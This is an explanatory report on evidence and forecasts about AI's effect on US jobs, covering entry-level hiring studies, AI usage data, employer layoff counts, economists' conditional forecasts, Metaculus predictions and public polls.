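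Data from more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles show similar timing. Graduates of 2021 and 2022 took fewer of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes had at the same stage, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT was released. These graduates also took fewer well-paid jobs in general, so the shortfall was not specific to exposed work.

Unemployment claims are a poor way to detect the problem the Stanford study describes. They cover people who have lost a job and qualify for benefits, so they leave out graduates whom nobody hires. The claims data also sort workers into just 22 broad occupational groups. The claims and payroll records can both be accurate if AI has slowed hiring without causing many layoffs.

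Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates affect employment overall but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed occupations. In the August 2026 revision of their study, allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the 18-point gap almost unchanged. However, their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software and finance.

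Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, but by November 2022 their young workers had fallen back to about their 2018–2019 position relative to others. ChatGPT can't have caused that decline, which came before its release. The gap then grew by another 17 points or so, and it kept growing after interest rates had peaked. The end of the pandemic boom alone should not have pushed these workers below their earlier position, so the later decline needs another explanation, and AI is a reasonable candidate.

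### Is the mix of jobs changing unusually fast?

*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, an October 2025 paper by Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution, measured how quickly the mix of occupations was changing. They added up the changes in each occupation's share of total employment between two dates, ignoring plus and minus signs, and halved the sum. This index is the share of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore the original mix. If office jobs fall from 60% to 57% of employment and all other jobs rise from 40% to 43%, the index is 3%.

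They then compared the period since ChatGPT's release with the years when computers and the internet spread through workplaces. After 33 months, the mix was changing only about one percentage point faster than it had in the internet era, and the speedup had begun before ChatGPT's release. They concluded that AI had not visibly disrupted the labor market as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, using payroll data through June 2026, also found no widespread displacement.

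An index of this kind can easily miss a change in a small group. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022. A 19% shortfall in that exposed group therefore amounts to at most about 1% of all jobs (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19). The index would move even less if older workers took some of those jobs, because it tracks occupations, not ages. The unemployment rate would also rise by only about a percentage point, even if all the missing young workers were looking for jobs.

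### The dispute over recent graduates

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put the unemployment rate for graduates aged 22 to 27 at 5.8% in the first quarter of 2025, when the rate for all workers was a little over 4%. About 41% of the graduates with jobs were underemployed, meaning their work did not usually require a degree. The figures came out shortly before Amodei's warning, and many commentators connected the two.

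Graduates may have struggled for reasons unrelated to AI. Employers have been hiring few people and laying off few, which is hard on anyone looking for a first job. Technology companies were also correcting for overhiring during the pandemic, and a tax change in 2022 made software developers more expensive to employ. Remote work may have made companies less willing to train beginners. Frank and colleagues point out that all these pressures began before ChatGPT and affected many of the occupations with high AI exposure.

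Job advertisements also fit a general slowdown. According to Frank and colleagues, economists at the New York Fed found that advertisements for junior and senior jobs fell at similar rates in occupations highly exposed to AI. If AI were mainly replacing beginners, junior advertisements should have fallen faster.

Some of the evidence that exposed graduates were doing worse was also an artifact of the data. Graduates of 2023 and 2024 who went into exposed occupations seemed to take longer to find work than their classmates, reversing the earlier pattern. But LinkedIn histories for these classes covered a shorter period. When Frank and colleagues counted only jobs that started within a year of graduation, the class of 2023 still found exposed jobs faster than other jobs.

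A weak market for graduates can't fully explain the decline, however. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that even among occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, employment of young people fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed. The gap extended to workers up to age 30. In occupations where most people have degrees, young workers did badly whether or not the work was highly exposed.

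### How people use AI at work

The Anthropic Economic Index, which the company launched in February 2025, tracks what people use Claude for. A program matches a sample of conversations to tasks in the O*NET database and labels each conversation as automation or augmentation.

Automation made up 43% of conversations in the first release, 49% in August 2025 and 45% in November 2025, so the shift toward automation that Amodei expected was not steady among individual users. The share was higher among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, at 77% of use in the September 2025 release. The index covers only one company's product, and the tasks people give Claude are not necessarily work that an employer would have paid someone else to do.

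The distinction between automated and augmented use nevertheless helps to explain the Stanford results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that occupations with more automated use had lost more young workers. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10% for each standard deviation of automation, a typical difference between occupations. The relationship weakened steadily with age. Augmented use had no significant link to young workers' employment and a small positive link to employment of workers over 40. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern, so the pattern is among the better evidence that AI is involved.

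Massenkoff and McCrory used the Anthropic data to measure observed exposure, which counts the tasks that AI can do and that people already give to Claude, with more weight on automation. In March 2026 they compared unemployment among the most exposed workers with unemployment among those with no exposure. The gap had changed little since late 2022, and Digital Applied (2026) notes that the change was statistically insignificant. They could have detected a doubling of unemployment among exposed workers. They did find that young people had become about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, although this result was barely significant. Their employment data come from a government survey of households, so the result gives the Stanford findings some independent support.

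### Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts US employers announce each month and the reasons they give. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) gives the totals for all cuts. The 2026 count of cuts attributed to AI comes from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same data.

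| January to November | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| Cuts attributed to AI | about 55,000 | 142,393 |
| AI's share of all cuts | 5% | 21% |
| Government cuts | about 300,000 | 23,794 |

Job cuts attributed to AI rose to 142,393, or 2.6 times their 2025 level. AI's share of all job cuts grew even faster because total cuts fell, largely after the 2025 wave of government layoffs ended. But the cuts attributed to AI equal less than 0.1% of the labor force, far too few to move the unemployment rate.

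The count of layoffs attributed to AI depends on the reasons employers state, so it can be too high or too low. A company may blame AI for layoffs caused by weak sales or overhiring because it would rather look modern than badly run, which critics call "AI washing". A company may also replace staff with AI and call it a restructuring, and the count leaves out people who were never hired because of AI.

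Monthly totals of announced job cuts also include cuts that may take years to carry out. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November 2026, more than 16 times the October figure. That month Procter & Gamble, based in Ohio, said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030, partly through automation. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November and Ohio employers 15,790, so this one plan probably accounts for most of the jump. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that compiles these figures, sees a broader change. He notes in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that consumer goods makers and insurers have joined technology companies in citing AI.

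### The missing white-collar jobs

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. Axios reported the estimate in November 2026 in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The two organizations attribute the gap to weak hiring rather than layoffs and name AI as a possible cause.

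The figure of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that office employment would have kept growing at its old pace, even though companies hired heavily during the pandemic and the labor force has recently been shrinking. The fall of 700,000 does not depend on it and is harder to dismiss, particularly because other kinds of work grew over the same period.

A rough calculation suggests that AI could explain some of the gap but probably not all of it. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI did 1.4% of all work in mid-2026. If half of that use automates work, as in their modest scenario, AI has taken over 0.7% of all work, equivalent to about 1.1 million of the roughly 163 million US jobs. This figure is probably on the high side because it assumes that cheaper services and new tasks created no extra work for people. The timing also counts against AI as the main cause, because white-collar employment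 has been falling since a few months after ChatGPT's release, when companies had barely begun to use it.

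## What economists, forecasters and the public expect

### What economists expect by 2030 and 2050

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected probability forecasts for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Neither Amodei's warning nor the scenarios from Anthropic's economists included probabilities. The survey ran between October 2025 and February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, people with a record of exceptionally accurate predictions. It took eight hours on average.

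Respondents first forecast the economy with everything they knew taken into account. They then made conditional forecasts, which assume that AI makes slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
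- **Rapid:** AI outperforms people at most mental and physical work. It surpasses all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, but don't specify how widely companies use it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% probability, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. All the other groups also considered the rapid scenario the least likely.

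| Economists' median forecast | Overall | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| Participation rate, 2030 | 61.0% | 61.5% | about 59% |
| Participation rate, 2050 | 58.3% | 59.2% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment rate, 2030 | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Unemployment rate, 2050 | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Unemployment at ages 20–24, 2030 | 9.5% | 9% | 11% |

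The overall forecasts stay close to past trends, even though economists thought moderate or rapid AI progress more likely than not. Their most common explanation was slow adoption, since electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. Part of the expected fall in labor force participation also comes from aging, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects will lower the rate to 61.1% by 2034, according to Calculated Risk's *Question 4 for 2026* (2025).

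Under rapid AI progress, the economists expect labor force participation to fall 7 points, from 62% in February 2026 to 55% in 2050. Under slow progress, they expect it to fall 2.8 points. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference to AI. That difference is 60% of the drop under rapid progress, which they describe as roughly half. In a population of about 270 million people aged 16 and over, it amounts to 11 million people, which they round to 10 million lost jobs. The estimate assumes that the slow scenario fairly represents an economy that AI barely affects. The Congressional Budget Office expects participation of about 62% in the late 2040s, so the economists' forecast is lower than the official projection even under slow progress.

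Most of those 10 million people would have left the labor force, which helps explain why economists expect unemployment of only 6% under rapid progress. If everyone in the 4.2-point gap kept looking for a job, unemployment in 2050 would be almost 13%. (With 55% of adults in the labor force, 6% unemployment is 3.3% of adults. Adding the 4.2 points makes 7.5% of adults unemployed, out of 59.2% in the labor force.) The same calculation for 2030 gives between 9% and 10%, close to the bottom of Amodei's range. Economists would also predict a large loss of work if AI progressed as fast as Amodei expects, but they think such progress is unlikely.

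Economists are also less worried about office jobs than Amodei is. They expect business and analytical jobs to grow from 20.4% of the labor force to 22% by 2050, or to stay at about 20% under rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, which assumes very capable robots, they expect skilled trade and industrial jobs to shrink to 8%. Superforecasters expect the share of office jobs to fall to 16%.

These medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. Combining the economists' distributions gives about a one-in-seven chance that participation falls below 45% by 2050 if progress is rapid. The sample is also small and not very senior. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other famous economists, and participants were younger and less cited than the economists Karger and colleagues had invited.

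### Why economists disagree

The economist Tom Cunningham argues that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by splitting the variance of forecasts, a measure of their spread, into its sources. In economists' forecasts of unemployment in 2030, disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounts for 15% of the variance, and disagreement about how fast AI will progress accounts for 0.2%. Most of the rest is each economist's own uncertainty.

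An example shows why the second figure is so small. Suppose two economists agree that unemployment would be 8% after rapid progress and 5% otherwise. One gives rapid progress a 7% chance and the other 20%, the lower and upper quartiles in the survey. Weighting the two outcomes by these chances gives forecasts of 5.2% and 5.6%, a gap of less than half a point. If one economist instead expected 4% unemployment and the other 6%, however much AI progressed, the gap would be two points.

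Two economists may expect different unemployment rates at the same level of AI because they disagree about recessions or immigration, and the calculation can't separate this from disagreement about AI's effects. Few of the economists think rapid progress is likely, so the result describes disagreement among them and does little to explain why they differ from Amodei. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may leave out the people who expect the fastest progress, and that the historical charts in the survey may have pulled forecasts toward past trends.

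Some evidence from a different expert panel supports their conclusion. That panel, surveyed in February 2026, considered the rapid scenario more likely but made similar economic forecasts.

### When AI could do all human work

AI researchers' estimates of when machines could do all human work depend heavily on the wording of the question. In the best-known survey, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023. The median date for AI that outperforms people at all tasks was 2047, according to Karger and colleagues. For full automation of every occupation to become possible, the date was 2116. The answers are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is a collection of tasks and the two questions therefore describe nearly the same situation. Neither question covers how quickly companies would adopt such machines.

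The survey is three years old, and AI has improved quickly since. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. This is one person's view, but it is earlier than either date from the 2023 survey, even though Erdil was among those in the field who expect a longer wait.

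### Metaculus's forecasts of US employment

The forecasting website Metaculus opened its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a web page of forecasts about US jobs, pay and education up to 2035, in April 2026. The forecasts come from Metaculus' *Labor Automation Tournament*, which has 93 questions and $35,000 in prizes.

Anyone can take part in the Metaculus forecasts. For each question, forecasters enter a probability distribution, such as the likelihood of each level of employment in 2035. Metaculus combines these into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and updates it with each new prediction. Five paid forecasters with strong records also take part and must explain their reasoning.

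The table shows the values that Metaculus dates to December 5, 2026. The brackets give the interquartile range, the middle half of the combined forecast.

| Question | 2030 | 2035 | Forecasters (2030, 2035) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US employment, change from 2025 | −0.9% (−6.2 to +3.2) | −2.2% (−11.3 to +4.5) | 42, 61 |
| The same, if AI benchmark scores stagnate | +0.9% (−3.4 to +4.9) | +0.7% (−5.2 to +6.0) | 36, 48 |
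| The same, if real GDP grows | −0.4% (−5.5 to +4.1) | −1.2% (−10.0 to +5.2) | 31, 41 |
| Unemployment rate of new graduates | 9.5% (7.1 to 11.7) | 10.5% (7.9 to 13.6) | 39, 54 |
| Long-term unemployment rate | 2.8% (1.5 to 4.9) | 3.9% (2.2 to 7.0) | 35, 50 |
| Software developers, change from 2025 | −6.7% (−21.9 to +5.3) | −10.4% (−31.8 to +4.9) | 45, 61 |
| Registered nurses, change from 2025 | +7.7% (+0.3 to +17.9) | +11.8% (+1.4 to +28.7) | 43, 56 |

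A 2.2% fall in employment is more serious than it sounds because the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth of about 3% over the decade. If the labor force grew in line with that projection and nobody left it, employment 2.2% below its 2025 level would mean unemployment of about 9% in 2035. The forecast for long-term unemployment, usually defined as 27 weeks or more out of work, suggests similarly high unemployment. The long-term rate peaked at about 4.4% in 2010, when overall unemployment was close to 10%.

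The forecasts have become less pessimistic since the hub opened. In its introductory post, Metaculus reported forecasts of a fall in employment of about 3% by 2035 and graduate unemployment of 12%. The three hardest-hit occupations (software developers, financial specialists and services sales representatives) were forecast to shrink by 17% on average. By December 2026, the average forecast decline for the same three was just under 10%.

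Forecasters expect employment in 2035 to be about 3 percentage points higher if AI stagnates than they expect overall, a difference of nearly 5 million jobs at today's level of employment. This is a rough measure of AI's effect and could be too high or too low. It may be too low because companies would keep adopting existing AI even if it stopped improving, and because the overall forecast already allows for some chance of stagnation. It may also be misleading because different people answered the two questions, and because a world in which AI stagnates could differ in other ways, such as a crash in AI investment. Part of the expected fall in employment also reflects the risk of recession, since the forecast is about one point higher if GDP grows.

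The paid forecasters also disagree. Ľuboš Saloky expects employment to fall by about 11% by 2035, counting people who give up looking for work. Patrick Molgaard expects displacement to lag behind what AI can do, and notes that employment of photographic process workers took five years to halve after 2010 even though digital photography had made their work nearly obsolete.

Some of the lost work may come as shorter hours. The median forecast for the average working week in 2035 is 36.5 hours, down from about 38 when the hub opened. This 4% drop is larger than the expected fall in the number of jobs.

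A typical question has 27 forecasters and none has more than about 60, so a few people can move the median. Metaculus's good record also comes mostly from questions with shorter deadlines. The wide interquartile ranges are therefore more informative than the medians. For employment in 2035, the range includes both normal growth and a severe decline.

### Metaculus's older questions

Several older Metaculus questions give much gloomier answers. In txmerritt (2023), in *Will the US unemployment rate reach 10% before 2031?*, the chance stood at 55% in November 2025. By June 2026 it was 50%, with 59 forecasters, according to the related questions listed under Metaculus' *When will the US labor force participation rate fall below 10%?*

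The question does not mention AI, so unemployment caused by a recession would also count. But unemployment has reached 10% in only three periods since 1948 (1982–83, 2009 and 2020). At that rate, the chance of it happening in any period of four and a half years is about 16%. Forecasters who say 50% must see an unusual risk, and AI is the obvious candidate.

*Will AI cause the US Unemployment Rate to exceed 10% before 2030?* is a market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. For the answer to be yes, AI must be directly responsible for at least 3 percentage points of the unemployment rate, and the market's creator decides whether it is. In April 2025 traders put the chance at 19%.

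The older participation forecasts are hard to reconcile with the hub's. In June 2026, 44 forecasters put participation in 2030 at 58.1%, lower than economists expect even under rapid progress. The median in Metaculus' *US Labor Force Participation Rate 2035* was 50.1% for January 2035, which would mean a labor force a fifth smaller relative to the adult population. The hub's forecast is for total employment to fall by only 2.2% by 2035. Only nine people had answered the 2035 participation question, so the hub's forecast deserves more weight.

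Forecasts for recent graduates conflict in a similar way. In September 2025, 46 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the unemployment rate for recent college graduates in the United States* (2025) gave a 34% chance that their unemployment rate would reach 20% or more for three months before 2030. The hub's forecast gives only a 25% chance that the rate will be above 11.7% in 2030. Both could be right if the rate spikes briefly before 2030, but the older forecast also predates more than a year of employment data.

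Other questions are about automation itself. In July 2025, the median forecast in Metaculus' *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems* (2024) was that AI would replace 14% of current workers in 2030 by doing their entire jobs, with an interquartile range of 6% to 28%. An earlier version of the question had closed at just under 10%.

The nearest question about remote work is on delegating tasks to AI, which workers could do and still keep their jobs. In Metaculus' *What percent of U.S. remote workers will delegate complex (>1hr independent tasks)* (2024), 20 forecasters expected 84% of US remote workers to hand AI complex, independent tasks of more than an hour at least three times a week in 2030.

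The most drastic forecast is for a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people. In Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the U.S.’s employment to population* (2024), the median forecast from 23 people was that 37.5% of the population would have jobs five years after AGI arrives, compared with a little under 60% now.

### What the public expects

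In June 2026, 71% of US adults said AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Only 5% expected more jobs. The share expecting fewer jobs rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%. More than half of this age group also felt more concerned than excited about AI, up from 47% in 2025. Job loss was also the leading fear in a 2026 Anthropic poll of the public, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*.

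The public looks less alarmed in a different kind of survey. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults through the polling company Morning Consult. They asked what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it, how much time it will save, whether it will work alone, and how long displaced workers will need to find a new job. They then ran each person's answers through their economic model, rather than asking for an unemployment forecast.

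The median respondent expects AI to match skilled professionals on six of eight listed tasks by 2030, but expects people to use it for only 40% of the work it can do, with about half of that use replacing human effort. In the model, multiplying these two shares by the share of all work AI can do (0.44 × 0.40 × 0.47) means AI would take over about 8% of all work. The answers imply a median unemployment rate of 4.6% in 2030, with an interquartile range of 4% to 6%.

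That figure only partly reflects what the public expects. It comes from the 3,259 people who answered all five questions, less than a third of the sample, and they may be more confident about AI than the rest. Korinek and colleagues also supplied assumptions the survey didn't ask about, such as how fast wages adjust and how many new tasks AI creates. Someone who expects AI to create no new work could give the same five answers and still predict much higher unemployment.

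Both polls can be accurate, because McClain and Park asked about the direction of change over 20 years, while Korinek and colleagues calculated its size in 2030. People who expect AI to destroy jobs may have a modest number in mind. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the public's median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 was 60%, higher than the economists' 58.3%. But 57% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists.
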